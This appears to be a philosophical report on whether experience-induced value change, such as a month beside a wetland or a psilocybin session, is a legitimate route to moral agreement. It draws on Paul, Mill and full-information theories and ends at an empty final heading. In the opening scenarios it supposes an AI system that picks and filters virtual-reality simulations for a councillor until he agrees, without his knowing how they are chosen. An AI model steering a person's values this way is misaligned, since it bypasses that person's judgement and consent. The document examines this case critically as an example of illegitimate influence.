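# Is value change induced by new experiences a legitimate route to moral agreement?

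## The question and the distinctions it needs

People's values sometimes change because of an experience rather than an argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Transformative Experience* lists parenthood, religious conversion, war and the death of someone close among the likely cases. Suppose two people disagree about what matters, go through such an experience, and come out agreeing. They may agree because the experience taught them something, or only because it changed them, and an observer may not be able to tell which. People can now use psychedelic drugs, virtual reality and conversational AI to bring on such experiences deliberately, in themselves or in others, which makes the problem more practical.

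### One wetland, four histories

Anna and Ben sit on a council that decides how a district uses its land. The council is considering whether to protect a wetland that nobody visits. Anna thinks it is worth protecting for its own sake. Ben thinks it is worth protecting only if it benefits somebody, and as far as he can tell, it does very little for anyone. A year later, both say it is worth protecting for its own sake. This could have happened in several ways.

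In one scenario, Anna and Ben each spend a month in a hut beside the wetland because they want to know what they are voting on. Either can go home at any time.

In another, each of them chooses a guided session with psilocybin, the active compound in "magic mushrooms". They read about the effects beforehand, sign a consent form and lie on a couch with a guide in the room. Once the drug takes effect, nobody can stop it for some hours.

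In another case, someone who wants to protect the wetland drugs Ben's food. Ben never finds out. He has a strange and moving evening and thinks differently afterwards.

In another case, an AI system picks virtual-reality simulations for Ben, measures how he responds, drops the ones that don't move him, and continues until he agrees. Ben can take the headset off, but he does not know how the system chooses what he sees.

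Most readers will think the drugged meal worse than the month in the hut, and the obvious reason is that Ben had no say in it. But the histories also differ in how much the wetland contributed to his change. In the hut Ben is looking at the wetland he has to judge, while on the couch he is looking at a ceiling. The simulations show him a wetland, but only the aspects of it that happen to move him. So Ben's control over the process can vary independently of his contact with the thing he comes to value, and it isn't obvious which matters more.

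### What changed in Ben

We can't tell much about what changed in Ben from his new answer alone, because he might simply have learned a fact. In *Preference Change*, Strohmaier and Messerli (2023) give the example of someone who is indifferent between two lottery tickets until they learn that the left-hand one is the winning ticket, and then they want it badly. Their preference between the tickets has changed, but they wanted to win all along. Strohmaier and Messerli call the preference between the tickets derived. A preference is fundamental if no other preference of the person justifies it, even together with their beliefs.

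Decision theory makes the difference exact. An option's expected utility is the sum of the worth of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. Suppose Ben rates draining the wetland at 0. Protecting it deprives the district of farmland, so he rates that at −10 if the wetland does nothing for the town and at +20 if it holds back floods, which he thinks is 20 per cent likely. The expected utility of protection is then 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × (−10) = −4, and Ben votes to drain. If a survey persuades him that the chance of flood protection is 60 per cent, the expected utility becomes 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × (−10) = 8, and he votes to protect, although he rates every outcome as before. Suppose instead that, without any survey, Ben returns from the hut counting the wetland's survival as worth 10 in itself. His two ratings for protection rise to 30 and 0, and its expected utility is 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 ×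 0 = 6. He again votes to protect, so the minutes of the meeting would not distinguish the two changes. But if Anna kept asking him why, he would soon mention floods in the first case and run out of further reasons in the second.

A good deal of moral disagreement may come from different beliefs about the facts. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, gives the example of two people who disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different social consequences. People in such disputes need better information rather than new experiences that change their values.

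Ben might also have acquired only a desire, perhaps because he is tired of quarrelling with Anna. In *Does valuing ice cream sandwiches make one a true gourmand and connoisseur*, the philosopher Ke Zhang describes a woman who thinks ice cream sandwiches are good but eats one only to win a bet. Zhang calls this "one-off valuing" and doubts that it is valuing, because her reason for wanting the sandwich has so little to do with her reasons for thinking it good. By contrast, another customer comes every Sunday, wants the sandwich for the qualities he praises in it, and would be upset to give it up. Thinking something good isn't enough either. Zhang imagines a music lover who grants the merits of death metal, has been to the concerts, and decides that it's not for her. Ben could likewise understand wetland ecology and agree that wetlands are splendid without caring about them.

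A value is a lasting standard by which a person ranks outcomes and ways of living. In *Understanding values*, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2022) gives six features of values that fit this definition well. For example, values are tied to feeling, hold across situations, serve as criteria for judging actions and people, and are ordered by importance. As a rough test, if Ben's values have changed, the change should show when a peat bog comes before the council and in what he is willing to give up for it. Value change is a lasting change in such standards, whatever caused it, so the hut and the drugged meal can both produce it. Schwartz thinks that people everywhere probably share ten basic values but order them differently. If that is right, most value change is a reordering of things a person already cared about to some degree.

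Writers on technology and ethics also use "value change" to describe changes in whole societies. Hopster (2022), in *Future value change*, gives the examples of sustainability, which became a widely held value only in the last decades of the twentieth century, and chastity, which has lost much of its moral weight in the West since the 1960s. A society's values can change in this way while hardly any individual's do, because the young replace the old. Ben's case concerns a change in one person's standards.

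No definition fully separates values from beliefs. Schwartz classes values as beliefs bound up with feeling, and Strohmaier and Messerli mention the possibility that fundamental preferences never really change and that people only gain information. This report distinguishes beliefs about how the world is from standards for ranking what is in it. That distinction leaves open whether a standard can be mistaken, and so whether Ben might have found something out when he came to care about the wetland.

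### Agreement and its imitations

Convergence means that people's values become less different. People easily confuse it with a shift of everyone's values in one direction. Imagine a scale from 0 to 10 for how much the wetland counts in itself, with Anna at 8 and Ben at 2. If a month in the hut moves them to 10 and 4, the average rises by two points, but they are still six points apart. If they meet at 5, they have converged completely and the average hasn't changed. A yes-or-no question can also hide the gap between them, since Ben at 4 and Anna at 10 may both say that the wetland counts in itself and still disagree about a drainage ditch when money is at stake.

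Compromise is a settlement that people accept while their values still differ. The council might protect the northern half of the wetland and drain the rest. Anna and Ben each give something up, and each still thinks the other is wrong. People can also agree without concessions when the same thing serves their different values. As Forethought points out, nearly everyone wants health and wealth because these serve almost any goal, and people who agree on such goods may disagree sharply once they have enough of them and must decide what to use them for.

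Outward conformity is a further case, in which Ben says what Anna says but keeps his own standards. Hassan, in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, recalls a 1936 experiment in which the psychologist Muzafer Sherif projected a spot of light in a dark room so that it seemed to move. People saw very different movements at first, but their descriptions became more alike when they had to give them to the group. Hassan finds fear of standing out a plausible explanation. If so, their perceptions may not have converged. But conformity can later become a real change in values. Forethought gives the example of polygamy among the Mormons, which the United States government pressed the church to abandon. In 1890 the church's president announced a revelation against it, and most Mormons today disapprove of the practice.

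Convergence can therefore have almost any cause. Hassan uses "arational" for causes of moral agreement that do not stem from rational moral debate, such as a speaker's good looks or the threat of punishment. Taken literally, that definition would put the month in the hut in the same class as the drugged meal, since neither is a debate. Whether they belong in the same class is a large part of the question.

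### Fair processes and correct results

A value change is legitimate when its process gives no one good reason to complain, whether or not the resulting values are correct. This includes people other than the person whose values change. If somebody drugs a councillor to change his values, the farmers who lose their land because of his vote have a grievance, even if he never has one.

Political philosophers draw the same distinction for courts and elections. Monaghan (2022), in *The Limits of Instrumental Proceduralism*, discusses David Estlund's point that a jury's verdict keeps its authority when the jury is honestly mistaken; otherwise every jailer would have to retry the case privately. A bribed judge's decision lacks that authority even if it happens to be correct. Similarly, if the wetland really is worth protecting for its own sake, the person who drugged Ben's food gave him a correct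 value but still wronged him. If it isn't, Ben may have come back from the hut with a mistaken value even though nobody wronged him.

Legitimacy and correctness may still be connected. Monaghan argues that a procedure passes legitimacy on to its results only if it is highly reliable. Doing slightly better than chance is not enough, as with a barista who guesses customers' orders using a coin weighted to be right 50.01 per cent of the time. Monaghan also holds that predictable failures undermine legitimacy in a way that honest accidents do not. Applied to Ben's case, this would count against a drug session that made people love whatever the guide happened to mention, however carefully they had consented to it.

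But the comparison with courts is hard to extend to values. A jury can be reliable or unreliable because the defendant either committed the crime or did not. John Rawls called a procedure "imperfect" when there is an independent standard of success that it sometimes fails to meet, and "pure" when the fairness of the procedure is the only standard. Philosophers disagree about which description fits the formation of values. If there is no fact about what the wetland is worth, a month in the hut cannot be a reliable or unreliable way of detecting it, and people can object only to the process.

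Keeping someone's values as they are can also be objectionable. The workshop abstract *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate value change nor prevent the legitimate kind. A system that steered Ben away from the hut because he was likely to come back different would also be interfering with him.

### The case for experience and the case against

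Those who defend experience as a route to agreement start from the limits of argument. An argument works from premises that the listener accepts. When Anna and Ben agree on every fact and still rank the outcomes differently, she has no shared premise left to argue from. On this view, Ben lacks acquaintance with the thing he is judging. The usual comparison is Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, who knows the physics of colour but has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room and does not know what seeing red is like. Mark Johnston, in *The Authority of Affect*, holds that detailed judgements of value require a sensory encounter with value, and that nobody can have that encounter while remaining detached. Hammond (2019), in *Feeling Values*, goes further and argues that certain emotional experiences are perceptions of value, which can justify moral beliefs much as sight justifies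 beliefs about colour. If so, Ben gave his original "no" without having perceived the value in question. His later agreement with Anna then counts for more than his earlier disagreement, and ruling out the experience because it would change him would keep him ignorant.

Critics reply that the process has changed the person who judges it. Ben is glad to care about the wetland after the drugged meal, but that is to be expected, because he now judges his history by the standards he acquired from it. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, makes this point about governments that steer citizens' choices by how they present the options. One proposed test is whether the citizens afterwards think themselves better off. Someone steered into adopting a child, against their wishes at the time, would probably think so, but "only because their values have changed". Paul and Sunstein (2025),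 in *As Judged by Themselves*, add that for life-changing choices the test may yield no single answer, because people might be happy whichever way they had gone.

Probability makes the criticism more precise. Ben's approval is evidence that he learned something only if approval is more likely after learning than after mere alteration. If, say, 95 people in 100 approve in either case, the likelihood ratio is 1 and his approval doesn't change the odds that he learned something.

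These positions are less opposed than they look. An experience could reveal a value even if the approval that follows is worthless as proof, since people may approve just as much of a change that taught them nothing. The defenders therefore need some sign of learning other than the learner's satisfaction. The critics must deal with the fact that Ben's earlier standards also had causes, and that he presumably approved of those standards too.

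### What kinds of evidence bear on it

Researchers can measure part of what is in dispute. They can question people about their values before an experience and again months later, and compare them with people who did not have it, as some trials of psychedelic drugs have done. A change in the average answer would show that values had shifted, but to tell whether people had converged, researchers would need to check whether the spread of answers had narrowed.

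It also matters what the change depends on. If people who take psilocybin come to value whatever their guide values, suggestion is a better explanation than insight. If a month in the hut changes minds about a living wetland, but a month beside a disused gravel pit changes nobody's mind about gravel pits, that is some reason to think the wetland itself causes the change. Facts about control bear mainly on legitimacy. They include whether Ben knew what was going on, whether he could stop it, and whether anyone was bypassing his judgement, as a manipulator does. His approval before and after the change should be recorded too, though the critics deny that the later approval can count for much.

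Whether a feeling can justify a judgement of value has to be argued and the arguments tested on hard cases, because no trial will establish the answer. The experiences L. A. Paul calls transformative are among the hardest cases, because they teach a person what they could not have known beforehand and change their core preferences at the same time.

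## What an experience can teach about value

The argument that experience is evidence about value has two premises. People can learn some facts about what an experience is like only by having it, and some of those facts bear on how good or bad something is. So, other things being equal, a person who has had the experience judges better than a person who hasn't. But other things are often not equal, because an experience can also distort a person's judgment. A shipwreck survivor, for example, knows more about shipwrecks than other passengers do, but may be worse at judging whether a ferry is safe.

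### What Mary learns

Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary is the standard support for the claim that some facts can't be learned without the relevant experience. Mary knows every physical fact about colour vision but has lived only in a black-and-white room. Most people think she still learns something when she leaves and sees a ripe tomato. Jackson concluded that physicalism, the view that all facts are physical facts, is false. The argument about value doesn't need that conclusion. David Lewis, a physicalist, held that Mary gains no new fact, only abilities such as imagining and recognising red. Even on his view, she could not have got these abilities from textbooks, and being able to imagine a thing may help a person judge it.

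Colour is an extreme case, though, and most new experiences resemble old ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects several replies along these lines. Elizabeth Harman argues that someone who looked after a much younger sibling has at least some evidence of what parenthood is like. Amy Kind thinks that a person with a good imagination can scale up gradually from babysitting. Nomy Arpaly blames our poor imaginations, which leave out details we could have worked out, such as that coffee would be cold by the time it reached a giraffe's stomach. These replies seem right about Ben, who has presumably stood in a wet field before, but they are much weaker for someone who was born deaf and is about to hear.

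Ben could also ask people who have stayed in the hut, but Sarah Moss points out a difficulty with such reports. Suppose half of those who give birth call it miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who may decline one can't assume that her own chance is a half. Likewise, if 60 in 100 visitors come back from the hut caring about the wetland, Ben can't put his own chance at 60 per cent until he has ruled out belonging to a group, such as people raised on farms, for whom the figure is much lower. If he stayed there himself, he would find out whether he comes to care about the wetland.

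### Mill's competent judges

John Stuart Mill applied the argument to pleasures in *Utilitarianism* (1861). Critics had complained that a morality based on pleasure was fit only for pigs. Mill replied that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity. He proposed that one pleasure is more desirable than another if all or almost all of those who know both decidedly prefer it, and not because they feel morally obliged to. A contented pig or fool may disagree, he argued, but only because they know just one side of the comparison.

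The test can be read in two ways. The judges' preference may be evidence of a quality the pleasure has regardless of what they prefer, as a wine taster's verdict is evidence of what is in the glass. Or their preference may be what makes the pleasure higher. Experience can improve someone's judgement only on the first reading, because on the second there is no independent fact for the judges to get right.

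Mill knew that some people who have experienced both higher and lower pleasures settle for the lower. He thought they had lost the capacity for the higher kind, as people easily do when they don't use it. That is plausible for a man who read poetry at twenty and can't concentrate on it at fifty. But without an independent way to tell who has lost the capacity, Mill could disqualify any judge who disagreed with him.

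Mill's question also differs from Ben's. Mill's judges compare pleasures, and what a pleasure is like affects how good it is. Ben has to decide whether a wetland that nobody visits is worth protecting for its own sake. His feeling in the hut is direct evidence of the value of staying there. To treat it as evidence of the wetland's value, he must also claim that the feeling is a perception of something outside him, which is why Johnston and Hammond defend that claim.

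### Changes that teach nothing

Experience can alter what people care about without teaching them anything. Take a man who tries heroin and within a year ranks it above his work and his children. He does know something that most people don't, which is how heroin feels. But he knew that fairly well after the first few doses, and his ranking went on changing for months. Whatever drove the later change, it wasn't the discovery of what heroin is like. (Many addicts never rank the drug highly at all. They crave it and think it worthless, so only their desires have changed.)

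Brain injury is a clearer case, because an injury isn't about anything. In 1997 Marianne Regard and Theodor Landis described patients who became preoccupied with fine food after damage to the front of the brain, usually on the right side. One was a political journalist who became a food columnist after a stroke. He learned nothing about food from the stroke itself, but he may have learned a great deal from the meals he ate afterwards. An event that conveys no knowledge of a subject can still put a person in a position to learn about it, so showing that someone's interest in food began with a stroke doesn't show that their later judgments about food are worthless.

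The hardest of these cases to dismiss builds on John Rawls's example of a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. Suppose a pill gives this pleasure to anyone who takes it. People who take it will say that nobody can understand until they have tried it, and they will be right, since counting grass on the pill really is delightful. But they have learned about the combination of grass and pill. If the pill would have made counting gravel just as delightful, their delight is no evidence about grass, though it might be a decent argument for taking the pill.

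These people's verdicts don't depend on the thing they are judging. A likelihood ratio measures such dependence. Suppose a month beside a wetland makes 60 people in 100 care about it if it is worth caring about, and 20 in 100 if it isn't. The ratio is 60/20 = 3, so an observer who began with even odds should move to 3 to 1, or 75 per cent, when one visitor comes back caring about the wetland. The ratio is 1 for the pill, and may also be 1 for Ben's approval of his own change.

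Nobody has a verified list of worthwhile and worthless wetlands from which to calculate such figures. Sinhababu, in *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, measures the reliability of a belief-forming process by the share of its beliefs that are true, but looks for indirect evidence of reliability to avoid assuming which moral beliefs are true. An investigator can check how well the process does on non-moral matters, whether it leads different people to contradictory moral beliefs (at least one of which must be false), and whether, given its history, it could be reliable only by coincidence.

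The pill fails because of how it produces delight in grass, which it would do whatever grass was like. The hut does reasonably well on non-moral matters, since Ben comes home knowing which birds nest there and when the water rises. The council would have to send more people to find out whether the hut leads them to contradictory verdicts.

All of this assumes that there is a truth about value. People who deny that can still say we learn from experience in a more modest sense. If Ben has always valued silence and finds that the wetland is the last silent place in the district, he has learned something that matters by his own standards. This changes only a preference derived from his values, not the values themselves. So the least controversial kind of learning from experience doesn't involve value change. Anyone who holds that experience can also correct a person's standards has to say what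 the corrected standards are more accurate about.

### Can introspection show that pleasure is good?

Introspective hedonism is the view that people can know the intrinsic value of pleasant and unpleasant experience directly by introspection (Pablo, *Introspective hedonism*). Sharon Hewitt Rawlette defends such a view in *The Feeling of Value* (2016). She argues that goodness is itself a felt quality that all pleasant experiences share, and that we get our concept of goodness from feeling it. If that is right, everyone who has ever enjoyed anything has experienced the same value, and people could converge on it even if they disagree about everything else.

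Sinhababu reaches a similar conclusion by appealing to the reliability of introspection. When people attend to what hearing is like, they find that sounds have volume, and they are hardly ever wrong about this. When they attend to pleasure in the same way, they find that it is good. He compares this step to Galileo turning his telescope on Jupiter. The telescope had proved accurate about distant things on earth, which was a reason to trust it about moons. Just as I expect your experiences of sound to have volume because mine do, I should expect your pleasure to be good because mine is.

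Sinhababu then argues that no other source of moral belief is independently reliable. Human societies have disagreed even about genocide, which many of them proudly committed, so the processes behind most moral beliefs must have produced many errors. Evolution also selected those processes for survival and reproduction, and it would be a coincidence if they led to moral truth as well. This leaves only the goodness of pleasure, so he concludes that pleasure is probably the only good thing.

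In *Against meta-ethical hedonism*, Carlsmith says he thinks it is a bad argument that we can learn pleasure is good just by feeling it. If the value of pleasure is a further property, irreducible to anything in the natural world, hedonists still have to explain how anyone detects it. Being directly acquainted with the feeling doesn't help, because the feeling is not that property. Hedonists want to treat the goodness of pleasure like the redness of a red experience, which must be as it seems. But redness in that sense is only a way of seeming, while goodness is meant to give people reasons to act.

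Sinhababu can avoid this problem by saying, as he does, that goodness and pleasure are the same natural thing, which would explain how we have access to goodness through introspection. But a critic can grant that introspection shows exactly how pleasure feels and still ask why "good", in the sense that guides a council's vote, should name that feeling. Sinhababu answers by appealing to simplicity and to a separate argument that good things are those that should please every possible moral perceiver. These are philosophical arguments that nobody finds by attending to an experience such as the taste of a peach.

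The argument would also do less to produce agreement than it seems to. Anna and Ben already agree that pleasure is good. They disagree about whether anything else is, and introspection can't settle that. To agree, they would have to be persuaded by argument that every other source of moral belief is unreliable. Ben's original view, that only pleasure is good, would then prevail. His month in the hut would have shown him only that being there was pleasant, and his new conviction that an unvisited wetland matters for its own sake would have come from an unreliable process.

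### What a fully informed person would want

Another approach is to ask what a person would want after having all the relevant experiences, instead of whether any single one is trustworthy. Full-information accounts do this by defining what is good for a person as what that person would want if fully informed, including about what the alternatives are like. These are theories of a person's own good, so they don't cover what a wetland is worth in itself. They are relevant here because they are meant to provide a standpoint from which someone could compare their values before and after an experience.

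Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, reconstructs how philosophers arrived at full-information theories of well-being. The simplest theory is that something is good for me if I desire it. That fails when I want a strong drug and don't know what it will do to me. So the theory should refer to what I would desire if I had full information. But I might be too slow to take the information in, so I also need the capacity to understand it. And to choose between two films I need to know how each would affect me, which only someone who has seen both can know. The resulting theory refers to a version of me who has lived all the lives available to me and reasons perfectly about means and ends.

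Richard Brandt gave the idea a practical form in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He calls a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind at suitable moments. A craving for a drug might fade under this treatment, but a love of music presumably would not.

Peter Railton refined this account because a fully informed person may need different things from the actual one. On the forum LessWrong, crazy88 and a co-author give the example of someone who wants to see a film. It is good for him to look up the session times, but his fully informed self already knows them and doesn't want to look them up. Railton therefore asks what the informed self would want the actual self to want, which makes the informed self an adviser.

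Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that no one could be this adviser. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, explains the problem by contrasting two choices. Someone choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream can taste both and remain the same person. Someone deciding whether to become sensitive to other people's feelings or stay stubbornly blind to them is choosing which sensibilities to develop and which to eliminate. Appreciating either life fully requires being a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would be so changeable that no personality would be left to prefer one of them. Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that such a person is vexingly hard to imagine, not that the person is impossible.

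Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, also called the approach unworkable. The adviser can't live all the lives at once, and if she lives them in turn, each affects how she experiences the next. Innocence is the clearest example. A woman who has spent twenty years in a large city can move to a remote village and keep all its customs, but she can't find out what it is like to keep them without having known anything else. Sobel's best remedy is for the adviser to live a life, forget it, live the next one, and recover all the memories at the end. But crazy88 and the co-author summarise his reply to this: suddenly remembering a life from a very different standpoint may be quite unlike having lived it. The process might also drive her mad. Or she might look on her ordinary self as we would look on ourselves after severe brain damage, and conclude that that self would be better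 off dead.

In 1988, J. David Velleman found a related problem in Brandt's version. Brandt wants people to picture the facts vividly, but they can picture the same facts in many ways, and a story may move them where a diagram doesn't. If so, there is no single answer to what a person would want after vividly picturing the facts.

### The same experiences in two orders

The order of experiences causes the same trouble. In this example, Ben again starts at 2 and Anna at 8 on the ten-point scale, and each votes to protect the wetland at any score above 5. Each will spend a month in the hut and a month with a family who would farm the drained land and badly need it. The month in the hut moves a person's score halfway to 10, and the month with the family moves it halfway to 0.

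| | Start | Hut, then farm | Farm, then hut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 2 | 6, then 3 | 1, then 5.5 |
| Anna | 8 | 9, then 4.5 | 4, then 7 |

If they go to the hut first, both end below 5 and vote to drain. If they go to the farm first, both end above 5 and vote to protect. Whoever schedules the visits therefore determines how both of them vote. In either case they have had the same experiences and know the same things, and the gap between them has fallen from 6 points to 1.5.

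More experience doesn't remove the effect of order. If they repeat the two visits many times in the same sequence, their starting points stop mattering, and both settle at about 3.3 when the farm comes last and about 6.7 when the hut comes last. The halving rule is invented, and real people may give more weight to the first experience than to the latest, but the outcome would still depend on order, even though the numbers would change.

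An example from Shemmer suggests how to interpret such a case. Suppose my fully informed self undergoes a religious conversion that the information permits but doesn't require. He will want me to convert too, but from my current standpoint that would be unreasonable. Shemmer proposes that an adviser may recommend only what the actual person could in principle reasonably accept, if necessary by relying on someone who can see the justification and whom they have good reason to trust. When the order of the visits changes the verdict, the information doesn't require either verdict, and an adviser who reports only the last one is reporting a view he holds because of the order in which the visits happened to occur.

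### How defenders reply

Some defenders deny that the adviser has to live the lives. gwern's *Against utilitarianism* summarizes Sobel's argument and the responses to it, including Anton Tupa's view that propositional knowledge is enough to assess a life, without taking up its point of view. This would solve the problems of order and innocence, but it would also remove most of the case for experience, because if an adviser can judge a life from a good description, Ben can judge the wetland from a good survey.

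In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu answers Rosati's further worry that people may not care what such an altered adviser wants for them. Rosati objects that the account identifies people with their current motives, though their ideals may conflict with those motives. Beaulieu replies that a person's ideals are among those motives. According to gwern, Beaulieu's answer about incompatible lives is that a good enough memory would let someone appreciate different points of view. That may be true for two careers, but it is less convincing for innocence, because someone who remembers not knowing something still knows it now.

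A more promising reply is to require less of the adviser. gwern says the weak point of Sobel's argument is its demand that the adviser never err, which no way of judging lives could meet. Stephen Campbell, in the same summary, would have the adviser compare lives in pairs and accept a rough ranking, as people do with flavours of ice cream. Norlin notes that Rosati's objections apply only if "full information" means everything there is to know about one's options. They don't apply if it means everything the person is capable of knowing, and Rosati might even accept the resulting account. But then two people with different capacities may both be fully informed and still want different things.

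crazy88 and the co-author replace the single adviser with a parliament. They imagine many versions of a person, each developed along a different path, who vote and trade with one another. Nobody needs amnesia, and conflicting verdicts become votes. No member has had all the experiences, however, and somebody has to choose the members. The authors admit that if most of the possible lives would drive a person insane, a random selection would produce a vote by the mad. They also grant that the members' missing experience might be fatal to a definition of what is good for a person. They offer the parliament only as a way of finding that out, and leave open whether its members would know enough for the purpose.

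The difference between defining what is good and discovering it also affects why anyone should demand experience. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) discusses theories on which desires make things good for people, and mentions a woman who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible. It seems natural to correct her desire, but David Enoch, quoted on gwern's page, asks what justifies that correction on such theories. We charge a watch's batteries because the watch is supposed to track a time that doesn't depend on it. If the watch's reading determined the time, a watch with a flat battery would also be right. Similarly, seeking more experience makes obvious sense if our desires can be right or wrong about what is good, but needs a special explanation if they can't.

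Treating informed preferences as evidence also makes the order effect less of a problem. If an investigator could send copies of Ben through the two experiences in both orders, his scores of 3 and 5.5 would average 4.25. Anna's would average 5.75, so the two would again vote on opposite sides, though their scores would be much closer than at the start. In both orders, the experiences would raise Ben's score and lower Anna's. Even this result depends on the choice of a hut and a farm, and a month with the engineers who maintain the flood defences might change both scores again.

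## Judging a change of values from before and after it

Before his month in the hut, Ben may not want to become someone who cares about wetlands. Afterwards he may be glad of the change. If so, he judges the same change differently before and after, each time by the values he holds then. People face this problem whenever an experience will alter the values they would use to decide whether to have it.

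### The vampire and the parent

In *Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of *Transformative Experience*, L. A. Paul (2014) imagines that you have one chance to become a vampire. The bite is painless and the change is permanent. All your friends have already done it and they love it. They drink the blood of cows and chickens, so they don't murder anyone. They say, "I'd never go back, even if I could," but they can't explain why to a human.

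Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something they could not have learned without having it, and personally transformative if it changes what they most care about. Becoming a vampire would be both. An experience can also have one feature without the other. People who taste durian, a pungent Southeast Asian fruit, for the first time learn what it tastes like but keep the same priorities, while a blow to the head might change someone's priorities without teaching them anything. Paul reserves the term "transformative experience" for experiences with both features.

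Paul's main real-life example is having a first child. In a talk for the website Edge, she argues that what matters most to parents is their attachment to a particular child, and nobody can know what that attachment is like until the child exists. Becoming a parent also tends to change people's preferences.

Both features interfere with expected-value reasoning. Strohmaier and Messerli set out the decision about a first child as a table. A couple can have a child or not, their relationship may last or fail, and their finances may be stable or unstable. That makes eight outcomes, and the couple need a utility for each. On Paul's account, they can't fill in the four that include a child because they lack the experience to imagine living them. Better probabilities wouldn't help without utilities to multiply them by. If an oracle told the couple exactly how parenthood would feel, they would then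 have two sets of utilities, their own and those of the parents they would become. The rule "maximise expected utility" doesn't determine which set to use.

Villiger (2024), in a survey also called *Transformative Experience*, identifies three premises of Paul's argument that critics can reject. Paul assumes that rational people deliberate by consulting their utilities, that what an outcome will be like is central to its value for them, and that they have to find this out by imagining it. Someone who judges choices only by whether they maximise expected utility can drop the first premise. A couple who started trying for a baby because it rained on a birthday could then have chosen rationally, provided the choice maximised their expected utility.

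Before Paul, Edna Ullmann-Margalit wrote about "big decisions" in 2006. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she held that such decisions change a person's core beliefs and desires, can't be revoked, and make them a different person. She concluded that nobody can make these decisions rationally in the usual sense. But people can still act reasonably by making the change smaller and keeping the option to go back, as couples do when they live together before marrying. By this standard, the hut is a more reasonable choice than the couch because Ben can try a weekend first.

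### Knowing enough beforehand

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul answers Elizabeth Harman's point about younger siblings by saying that if looking after one really taught Harman what parenthood is like, then becoming a parent was not transformative for her, because the transformation had come earlier. This answer is consistent, but it means that whether parenthood is transformative depends on each parent's history. The more people have brought up siblings, the fewer parents Paul's argument covers. Amy Kind's appeal to imagination is a more serious problem for the argument, because it makes the difference between ordinary and transformative experiences one of degree, except perhaps where someone gains a new sense.

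Others think people can rely on testimony instead of imagination. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa describe a mystery box that gives everyone who looks inside a good experience, though nobody can describe the experience. It seems rational to look. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, likewise argues that a woman who can't imagine motherhood can still decide rationally by relying on what others say about its value. Sarah Moss's warning that a person may belong to an exceptional group counts against relying on such testimony.

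Paul's main objection to testimony is different. She thinks people should make such choices authentically, by their own grasp of what the life would be like for them. In the Edge talk, she describes a woman who is happily childless and thinks of herself as someone who doesn't have children. Suppose all the research shows that parenthood would change her preferences and that she would then rate her life far more highly. If she simply maximises utility, she should replace her present self with the parent. Paul finds this alienating, and I think most people would. But the objection is to letting the later self's ratings decide, and it would apply equally if the woman could imagine parenthood perfectly.

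Strohmaier and Messerli report an analysis by Mathony and Messerli of studies in which people predicted how happy some event would make them. People were wrong about transformative events as often as about other events. This suggests that Paul's cases are not special, and that people also predict their reactions to ordinary events poorly.

People may also know enough to decide without knowing everything that matters. In a model by Reuter and Messerli, a woman gives her partner's wishes 40 per cent of the weight in her decision, money 35 per cent, and the unknown experience of parenthood 25 per cent. Her partner is wholly in favour of a child, and money favours neither option, so its weight is split equally. Without the experience, having a child scores 0.4 + 0.175 = 0.575 and not having one scores 0.175. Even if the experience counted entirely against having a child, not having one would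 score only 0.425. The model fails if parenthood also changes the weights, but Reuter and Messerli found that parents and non-parents gave similar ones. Critics reply that people give the experience a low weight only because they find it hard to evaluate.

Paul's own solution is to choose by asking whether you want to discover who you will become, whatever that turns out to be like. This works better for trying durian than for having children, since a child presumably deserves parents who wanted more than a discovery. It also doesn't help anyone who has to choose between two transformative options. Strohmaier and Messerli add that it fails Paul's own standard. If an authentic choice requires imagining the outcome, then a choice made for the sake of discovery isn't authentic either, because it doesn't require imagining the outcome.

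### Approval beforehand

Even if Ben knew exactly how the hut would change him, he would still have to decide whether to let it. One possible rule is that a change of values needs prior endorsement, meaning that the person approves of it before it happens.

Derek Parfit's example of a young Russian shows the appeal of this rule. The man is a socialist who will one day inherit a fortune, and he fears that he will then lose his ideals. He tells his wife that if he does, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. He may well end up rich and contented, but that would not answer his earlier objection. Yoaav Isaacs reaches a similar position from decision theory. He thinks people should maximise expected utility by their current beliefs and utilities, even if that means preventing a later self from getting what it wants.

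But a strict requirement of prior endorsement would forbid a good deal of growth. A man who despises his neighbours' religion doesn't want to come to respect it, and may see that change as corruption. If his values can't legitimately change without his approval, he can't legitimately lose his contempt, because it is the reason he withholds approval. Few ten-year-olds would approve of what they will care about at thirty. The values people use to approve or reject a change also fail the requirement, because nobody approved of them in advance.

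Ullmann-Margalit suggests asking which preferences a person would prefer to have. Harry Frankfurt's drug addict wants the drug but wishes he didn't. He could therefore endorse losing the desire, and a man who is ashamed of his contempt for his neighbours could endorse losing it. This doesn't help with a man who is proud of his contempt. And as Strohmaier and Messerli point out, preferences about preferences can change too, in which case the earlier and later selves disagree about which preferences to have.

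A weaker and more plausible rule requires people to approve of the process beforehand, but not of any particular result. Ben goes to the hut because he wants to know what he is voting on, and he accepts that he may come back different. The contemptuous man might agree to live among his neighbours for a year without wishing to admire them. This rule distinguishes the hut from the drugged meal and still leaves room for growth. It also fits a duty that Akhlaghi defends, not to interfere when others autonomously choose a transformative experience to discover who they will become. Its drawback is that someone can approve of a process and end up with values that would have horrified them.

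### Approval afterwards

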